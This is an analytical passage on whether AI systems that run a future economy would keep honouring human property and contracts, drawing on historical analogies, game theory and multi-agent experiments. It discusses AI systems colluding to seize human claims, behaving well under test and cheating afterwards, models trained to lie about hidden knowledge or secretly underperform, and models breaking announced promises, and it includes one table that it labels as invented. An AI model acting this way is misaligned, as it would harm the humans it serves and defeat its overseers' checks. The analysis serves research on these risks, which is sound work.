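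Assadi replies that such lines can move. He cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for the poem "First They Came". According to Assadi, Niemöller supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against people he considered Jewish. He became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

Niemöller and the regime classified some members of his congregation differently. An AI order might have similar borderline cases. Filan says he would count a digital emulation of a human brain as human, but AI systems might not. Some AI systems might also hold property on behalf of humans or be partly owned by them. Any of these systems would have reason to fear a rule against humans, while a system with no human connections could consider itself much safer.

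Another reply is that alliances seldom follow the most obvious division. In 1914 Germany and Britain went to war despite their closely related royal families, and Germany allied with the Ottoman Empire. Assadi observes that most natural ways of dividing the world don't lead to war, and asks why AI systems would unite against humans when they could form rival alliances that each include both humans and AI systems.

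This argument is good as long as humans still have something to contribute. Germany wanted the Ottomans as allies because they had an army and controlled the route from the Mediterranean to the Black Sea. If humans have no comparable strength, AI systems competing for allies might ignore them, and Assadi accepts that the alliances might then include only AI systems. Taking human property also requires much less unity among AI systems than a war of extermination, since it may be enough for most of them to stop enforcing human claims.

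Assadi thinks humans could make the line between humans and AI systems more dangerous by denying AI systems any rights, because every AI system would then share the same grievance. He recalls that in 1804 Jean-Jacques Dessalines, Haiti's ruler after its slave revolution, ordered the killing of the French who remained there. Granting AI systems rights would remove that grievance, but humans and AI systems would still be just as easy to tell apart.

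### What does the treatment of animals show?

People kill billions of animals a year and still trust each other in business. Tenants, for example, don't treat a landlord's eating chicken as a reason not to sign a lease. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people did not respect the property rights of dodos, and that the law protects animals only as far as human values and tastes require.

Assadi says people can't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, but this doesn't settle how AI systems would regard humans. Filan suggests that AI systems might develop forms of cooperation as far beyond humans as a joint-stock company is beyond ants. The systems might then find humans too slow and limited to include.

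Assadi responds with the example of a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, and might not even after ten years of lessons, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. In Assadi's view, the seller takes part in the economy at the level he understands, and humans could do the same among AI systems as long as both had started out in the same property system.

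The example shows that a gap in sophistication doesn't always lead to robbery. But the ice cream seller is protected by a government that Amazon doesn't control, and most of that government's voters have more in common with him than with Amazon. In a society run by AI systems, the stronger party would also run the courts and the police. So the seller's safety is poor evidence about what Amazon would do if it could write the law.

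Filan also points out that animals seem to understand not wanting to be killed, yet people don't protect them even from that. Assadi answers, as he did about pigs, that animals don't respect such rules themselves. Humans could respect them, but he would not be at all optimistic about humans' prospects if they instead waged a terrorism campaign against AI systems.

The biggest difference is that nobody has promised a hen anything, so a farmer who takes her eggs breaks no agreement, and his neighbours learn nothing about how he treats agreements. He would look much less reliable if he had signed a contract with the hen and his neighbours used the same kind of contract with him. The treatment of animals shows that people can trust each other without owing anything to outsiders, but not how they would react if one of them stopped honouring obligations they had all recognised.

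However, AI systems might not see respecting human property as a serious obligation. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board of options. They expect the people to end up with nearly all the real power, even if nobody can predict when or how. This seems right for a city that mice govern. But Assadi expects AI systems to own most property, so humans in his scenario would be more like mice with a small pension. The people of that city would have less reason to overthrow its laws, but they could also stop the pension without much disruption.

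Yudkowsky and Soares add that until fairly recently people often ignored the property rights of humans from other cultures. Assadi thinks critics exaggerate how often conquerors took everything. He tells Filan that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and that the princes of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. He also says the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead.

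In each case the conquerors had a use for the people they spared. Assadi says the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to rule, and the Mongols could tax Chinese farmers only if they kept farming. Humans who lived on rents and dividends would not be useful to an AI order in either way.

### Inspecting a partner's mind

A lender judges a borrower by its record because it can't see what the borrower intends. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have an alternative, since they might be able to inspect each other's minds or, if that is too hard, redesign themselves to be easier to check. A lender could then learn directly whether the shipping line that stopped paying its human shareholders planned to cheat other AI systems, and would no longer need its treatment of humans as evidence.

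Game theorists have studied a simple version of this idea, in which programs read each other's code before they act. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two programs each cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both cheat, each gets 0. A program that cheats a cooperator gets 3, and its victim loses 1. Each program gets more by cheating, whatever the other does, so players that can't read each other's code both cheat and get 0.

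This result does not apply to a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. If the owner of one copy replaces it with a program that cheats, the code no longer matches, so the remaining copy cheats too and that owner gets at most 0.

CliqueBot is an extreme example of selective promise-keeping because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It would cheat any human, and its copies would trust it no less for doing so. But it also cheats a program that differs from it by a single character, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes such early designs as brittle. A later program, DupocBot, cooperates whenever it can find a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It can work with programs written quite differently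 from itself, and none of them can exploit it.

Duclaux and colleagues let eight such programs compete in simulations where the more successful ones spread. Under their main assumptions, every starting mix they tried ended in full cooperation. When the programs had only partial information about each other, more information generally led to more cooperation. The researchers present this as a warning that AI systems meant to check each other for humans might instead cooperate against humans.

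They also prove that inspection achieves nothing if each program can change its behaviour without changing what the other sees. Testing has the same weakness. Assadi thinks it would clearly be useful to simulate a possible business partner in a thousand situations to see whether he commits fraud, but a partner who can tell a simulation from a real deal can behave well in all thousand and cheat afterwards. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the known problem that AI systems sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

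Assadi objects that real AI systems are not like these short programs. A neural network consists of billions of numbers, and he describes such networks as opaque even to themselves. Two systems could exchange all those numbers and still not know what the other would do. Early in 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported that agents that read each other's code did not yet have practical applications.

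More recent research on detecting lies in language models mostly supports him. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to hide something and then tested them. One model believed that its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

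Three of their detectors used the model's internal activity or the probabilities it gave to different answers. These scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. A fourth detector, which read the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models that revealed their secrets in that reasoning. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

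These scores matter for the shipping line. Suppose selective keepers are rare, so that after the line cheats its human shareholders, other AI systems think there is only a 10 percent chance that it will keep its promises to them. A lender asks whether the line plans to cheat AI systems too. The line says no, and a detector classes the answer as honest. The table assumes that the detector is as accurate on lies as on honest answers.

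| Accuracy of the detector | Chance that the line keeps its promises to AI systems |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10% |
| 65% | 17% |
| 82% | 34% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |

The lender needs a detector that is more than 90 percent accurate before it considers the line more likely than not to repay. With the weaker detectors, the line would still lose most of its loans because of the breach.

Other results are more encouraging for mutual inspection. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on false statements about the text in front of the model. The probes could also detect when most of the test models were denying a hidden goal. On a measure of how reliably a probe ranks lies above honest answers, they scored between 90.4 and 99.7 percent for five of the eight models, but only 63 percent for a model that secretly underperformed at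 maths. A lender would also have to decide in advance how suspicious an answer must look before it refuses a loan, which is harder than ranking lies well.

A detector may catch one kind of lie and miss another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that this often happened in earlier tests, particularly when nothing in the conversation revealed the lie. A lender could therefore not assume that a detector developed on lies to humans would catch a lie about a contract between AI systems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest case for detection as a model with one internal feature that is active whenever it deceives, but models may not have such a feature.

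Researchers have also trained language models to describe another model's internal activity in words, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Some of these models, called activation oracles, can answer questions about that activity, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that they still often make things up. A related method also makes things up often, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) finds that further training does not lower its rate of false claims.

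Assadi is therefore right about today's systems, but his argument is about AI systems that might run an economy decades from now. Those systems could have much better tools for inspecting each other, and strong commercial reasons to make themselves easy to inspect. They could also be better at hiding things. Even good inspection might be too expensive to use on every deal, in which case a partner's record would still matter. An AI system might also worry about systems that didn't exist yet, even if it could see that nobody planned to rob it today.

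### Building an enforcer or a successor together

Two AI systems that can't read each other's minds might build something they both trust. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could oversee the construction of a third AI system to represent their joint interests. Assadi uses the term "treaty bot" for an AI system that the parties to an agreement design to enforce it. If two AI systems each owned a stock of computer chips, for example, they could put a treaty bot in charge of the locks. Neither would then need to rely on the other's reputation.

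Yudkowsky and Soares think humans couldn't join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. A human could hire an AI system to check the design, but would then have to trust that system.

Assadi doubts that treaty bots would remove the need for trust, even between AI systems. One party might hide a back-door in the design that a less sophisticated party might not be able to find. Checking the design isn't enough, because somebody could tamper with the system once it was running. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which examines how AI agents can trust transactions on a blockchain, lists back-doors and tampering among the threats.

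Less sophisticated AI systems would be in much the same position as humans. They would have to accept an enforcer whose design they couldn't inspect, so they might prefer ordinary courts and partners with good records. The divide would then be between those who can inspect the design and those who can't, rather than between AI systems and humans. This helps humans only if the most capable systems still need the others.

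A joint successor would go further than an enforcer. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that several AI systems might build a single one that combined their goals, or even fuse their minds, to avoid wasteful competition. Assadi tells Filan that merging seems pointless to him and that nobody has a use for the existing technique of averaging two models. But a successor built from scratch wouldn't depend on that technique, and avoiding competition would be a good reason to build one.

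A successor would end the relationship that makes a reputation valuable, so the benefits of being trusted would be what Cole and Kehoe call transient. If ten AI systems expected to hand everything over to a successor in five years, none of them would need the others' trust after that. They would still need it while they negotiated and built the successor, since each could try to rig the design. If one system had just robbed humans, the others might keep it away from the work, unless they thought it cheated only humans. After the handover, whether the successor honoured human claims would depend on the goals its builders had given it.

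Agreeing on those goals might be hard. Assadi notes that even fully rational parties can fail to reach a bargain, either because they can't bind themselves to keep it or because each has private information about its own strength. A successor would solve the commitment problem. But the systems would still have to agree on how strong each one was to decide how much weight its goals should get, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength.

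### What would make human claims hard to separate?

Even AI systems that trusted each other completely would have to separate human property from their own before taking it. Assadi expects AI systems to join the existing economy gradually because their skills develop unevenly. He writes that today's models can beat most professional programmers in contests but struggle to book a flight. If humans and AI systems worked together for a long time, their property could become thoroughly mixed. In the earlier illustration, where human claims are worth 20, a seizure would not be worthwhile if sorting out ownership cost more than 20.

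Humans and AI systems might hold identical bonds in the same company. Defaulting on all the bonds would also hurt the AI holders, so to default only on the humans, the company would need to know who owns each bond. Germany treated holders of identical Dawes bonds differently according to their country, and such discrimination might be easier in an AI order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a reputation system for AI agents depends on persistent identities, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. The records that allowed AI systems to trust each other could therefore also show which bondholders were human.

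Human owners might be able to protect themselves by selling their bonds to AI buyers before a default, much as foreigners can sell a government's bonds to its own citizens. But AI systems could close the market, as Germany's creditors did in 1934, or announce that they would not honour any bond that a human owned on a certain date. If buyers thought there was a 30 percent chance of such an announcement, they would pay only about 70 for a bond that would otherwise be worth 100.

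Resale would protect humans less than it protects holders of sovereign debt. A foreign lender who sells a government's bonds can take the money home, where that government can't seize it. Humans in an economy run by AI systems would have nowhere else to take their money. They could exchange a risky bond for cash, land or shares, but the same AI systems could refuse to honour those claims too. Resale can therefore protect humans against a single company that cheats them, but not if AI systems collectively refuse to honour human claims.

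Shared courts would also link human and AI claims. If the same judges ruled on human and AI contracts, an order to ignore human claims might make AI systems doubt the judges' independence. This matters only if AI systems need those courts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) considers how agents could make binding promises through existing human arrangements, such as legal contracts, or through new ones designed for agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that agreements between agents name arbitrators and rules of evidence, but warns that disputes would be resolved only at human speed.

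AI systems that made thousands of deals a minute might set up faster courts to save time, with no plan to cheat humans. The old courts would then handle mostly human cases. Years later, because the courts were separate, AI systems could stop enforcing the old courts' judgments without casting doubt on their contracts with each other.

Mixed ownership is the last possible tie between the interests of humans and AI systems. Assadi expects many organisations to include both, and he suggests to Filan that the company that builds an AI system could own part of it. Humans who owned the company would then receive part of the system's wages. But if humans and AI systems each own half of an ordinary company, cancelling the human shares makes the AI owners richer. And if every AI system owes part of its wages to humans, all of them gain by abolishing the payments, so mixed ownership could unite AI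 systems against human claims.

Human claims would be safer if some AI systems earned fees from managing them. Suppose an AI system manages the human claims worth 20 and charges 1 percent of their value each year. If it values each year's fees at 0.95 times the previous year's, its future fees are worth 3.8 today, so it has a reason to oppose a seizure. The other systems could offer it 4 to change sides and still keep 16, but it would have to trust them to pay while they were breaking their promises to its clients.

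## Do today's AI agents treat humans and other AI systems differently as partners?

An AI lender would refuse a shipping line that had cheated its human shareholders only if it took a borrower's record into account and treated conduct towards humans as evidence of conduct towards AI systems. Researchers can already study both conditions in language-model agents (AI systems in which a language model decides what to do), but so far they have mostly studied the first.

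### Do agents respond to a partner's record?

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran about 4,400 small societies of AI agents, using fifteen OpenAI models and, for some tests, three Claude models. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with meaningless names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave each agent ten more points to divide, some of which it could keep.

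In one test, Chen wrote a history in which each group favoured its own members, but one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. With the group names hidden, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, and the four smallest gave more to the stingy insider. When Chen displayed the names, two of the mid-sized models went back to favouring the insider, so a group label can outweigh how a partner has treated the agent.

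Agents also reacted to cheating that did not involve them. After agents saw in the log that a member of their own group had cheated, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave the cheater nothing, and almost every agent on 14 of the 15 spent a point to disavow the cheater publicly. They treated the rest of the group much as before. Several models were still more lenient towards a cheater from their own group than towards one from the other group.

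This looks like the behaviour that Cole and Kehoe expect of the oil company, but giving someone points is not the same as trusting them, because the recipient cannot give anything back. An agent that withholds points may be punishing the cheat rather than protecting itself. Experiments on unfair offers have the same ambiguity. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) asked five language models to judge 60 proposals for splitting $30 between two other players. Several punished unfair proposals at a cost to themselves.

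The donation game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) isolates reputation better. One agent can pay a small cost to give another a larger benefit, and the recipient can never repay it. A selfish agent therefore gains by giving only if other agents hear about the gift and treat the giver better. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that gossip can sustain cooperation in this game when the agents read each other's messages before they act.

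*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested open-source models in a repeated game where each player does better in any one round by cheating. People cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when their partners changed. Most of the models either cooperated a lot in both cases or cooperated more with changing partners. These models did not seem to respond to what an agent can lose by cheating a lasting partner.

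### Trust games with a labelled partner

Trust games are closer to lending. A model starts with $10 and sends some to a partner, the experimenters triple what it sends, and the partner decides how much to return. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, varied the partner's past record and told the model whether the partner was a person, a user of an AI assistant or an AI agent.

Before the games, they trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented documents. One set described people who use AI assistants as mostly wanting to help others, and another as mostly wanting to exploit others. The models then read about ten past exchanges in which the partner had repaid generously. Those trained on the hostile documents sent an average of $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to an AI user with the same record. Those trained on the friendly documents sent about $8.60 to each.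 So a good record earned less trust when the training documents had described the partner's group as exploitative.

When the models had no record to go on, the hostile training changed what they sent to an AI agent less than it changed what they sent to a person or an AI user. This is some evidence that models can hold separate opinions of humans and AI systems.

The models also treated low returns differently depending on whether a person had chosen them. After ten exchanges in which a person had returned little, the models with hostile training sent that person an average of 8 cents. When a random device had produced the same low returns, they sent $7.19. The difference was smaller in a second model, OLMo, which sent $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device.

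However, the records described the partner's earlier victims only as "previous participants", so they can't show whether a model would give more weight to a cheated AI agent than to a cheated human.

### What does a human label change?

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents treated humans more fairly than other AI agents in a simple test with 64 agents, the opposite of what might be expected if they saw humans as outsiders. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients. Option 7 was roughly neutral, and lower numbers favoured the recipient from the agent's own group.

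When both groups consisted of AI agents, the average choice between an insider and an outsider ranged from 2.8 to 4.7, depending on how much the outsider lost. When the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the average rose to between 6.7 and 7.0, and the favouritism disappeared. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating humans well that applies only when they believe they are dealing with humans.

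But these agents gave up nothing by being fair, because they were dividing points between others. Chen found that group labels had much less influence once agents could keep points for themselves. Among the models that showed a clear label effect, the effect fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2. The agents' fairness towards humans might also change if they could gain by taking from them.

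*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether models are more willing to believe other AI systems. It gave 12 open models questions from nine sets of tasks, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3 percent of trials when the participants were unlabelled, 17.4 percent when they were labelled as AI assistants and 11.8 percent when they were labelled as human. The difference between the human and unlabelled conditions was not statistically significant. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the effect of the AI label.

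So these models gave some extra weight to AI opinions without clearly discounting human ones. Judging who is likely to be right is different from judging who will keep a promise. A model could rate humans as worse at logic puzzles and still rate cheating them as wrong. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) also tests judgements of ability, because it uses a number-guessing game in which the best guess depends on how rational the other players are.

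### Promises and loans

Models often don't do what they say they will. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models in six games, having them announce a move publicly and then choose one privately. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6 percent of scenarios. Most of them usually gave no sign in their written output of noticing that they were breaking a promise.

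Each game was played only once, so a model had no later partner to impress, and the result doesn't rule out that reputation affects these models. Some of the broken promises also helped the other players. But the result suggests that today's models can't be relied on to keep their word simply because they gave it.

An agent may also promise something it cannot do. For example, an agent with no way to store information might promise to remember something for the next conversation. *Empty Commitments* (2026) treats such promises separately from those an agent could have kept. The agent in this example would have misjudged its abilities rather than acted in bad faith, and other agents would need to tell the two apart.

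Recent simulations of lending don't test what happens when a borrower acts in bad faith, refusing to repay a debt it could pay and then looking for a new lender. In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026), language models make decisions for 15 borrowers, but the lending system can seize their collateral, so lending doesn't depend on trust. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game in which eight creditors decide whether to renew their loans, and the borrower runs out of money if too many withdraw at once.

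### The preference for AI-written text

The best-known evidence of bias against humans began with a 2024 experiment, *AI-AI Bias*, now mainly of historical interest because its models are so old. Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked models to choose between products using descriptions written by a human and by a language model. The version published in 2025 covered 109 products, 100 academic papers and 250 films, and used five models both to write the descriptions and to choose between them.

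Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed those results. For products, the five models chose the item with GPT-4's description 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges. But models did not clearly favour their own writing over other models' writing. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

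Human sellers could lose business because of the models' preference for AI-written descriptions, but this preference is weak evidence about trust. Laurito and colleagues never told the models who had written each description, so the models may have been responding to the style. A human seller could get the same advantage by having an AI system write the advertisement. A model that favours AI prose might also still refuse to deal with an AI system that had cheated a human.

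### An experiment on broken promises to humans

None of these experiments tests whether AI agents will trust a partner they know has broken a promise to a human. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) tests almost the reverse, giving a model the record of how a human treated several AI agents and asking it to predict how the human will treat the next one.

The missing experiment could use an ordinary trust game. An AI agent promises to return half of what a human's money grows to, then keeps it all. Other AI agents, which lost nothing, read the record and decide how much of their own $10 to send to the cheat. A separate set of agents reads the same record, except that the victim is an AI agent. Both versions need a comparison in which the agent keeps its promise.

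These invented results show how to read such an experiment:

| Victim or partner in the record | Sent if the agent kept its promise | Sent if it broke its promise | Loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | $8 | $3 | $5 |
| Human | $8 | $7 | $1 |

Here the agents apply two standards, because cheating a human damages the cheater's reputation only a fifth as much as cheating an AI agent. If both losses were $5, the agents would be applying one standard. The loss might even be larger for cheating a human, given how favourably Wang and colleagues' agents treated humans.

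Researchers would also need to separate distrust from punishment. Kumar and colleagues used a version of the game in which the recipient can't return anything, so sending doesn't depend on trust. If agents sent the cheat less in that version too, at least part of their reaction would be punishment or dislike. It would also help to ask agents how much they expected to get back in the standard game. For joint tasks, *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) suggests measuring trust by how often an agent uses part of its limited budget to check a partner's work.

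A further version of the game could test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI systems wouldn't count theft from humans as theft. Before playing, some agents would read that most AI systems that cheat humans deal honestly with each other. If only these agents kept trusting a partner known to have cheated humans, a reputation for cheating humans would matter only until it became common for AI systems to cheat humans but not each other.

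### What can such games show?

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about future AI systems with lasting goals and property of their own. The dollars and points in these games are worth nothing to an agent once the game ends. In Chen's study, the model made each test decision in a separate request, with no memory of its previous decisions. An agent like this has no savings or old age to worry about, so the games can't test Assadi's argument that AI systems would respect human property out of self-interest.

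The results may not hold for the next version of the same model. Chen found that rewriting the instructions in plain prose could remove the effect of past dealings on some smaller models. Kumar and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about users even when hostile documents made up only 1 percent of its training text.

But the proposed experiment could show whether present training leads a model to apply the same standard to human and AI victims. The same model would be given the same record with only the victim's label changed, so a consistent difference would have to come from how it had learned to treat that label, whether or not it had any property to protect.

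The standard that early systems adopt could also influence later ones, because many of Chen's agents copied what they saw others do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions when the societies created their own history. After Chen gave it an invented history in which each group favoured itself, it gave insiders 5.6 points more than outsiders on average. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured insiders by only 0.8 points after the same kind of history, so some models copy favouritism much less than others. Agents that read thousands of records in which others cheated humans but kept trading with each other might copy that too.
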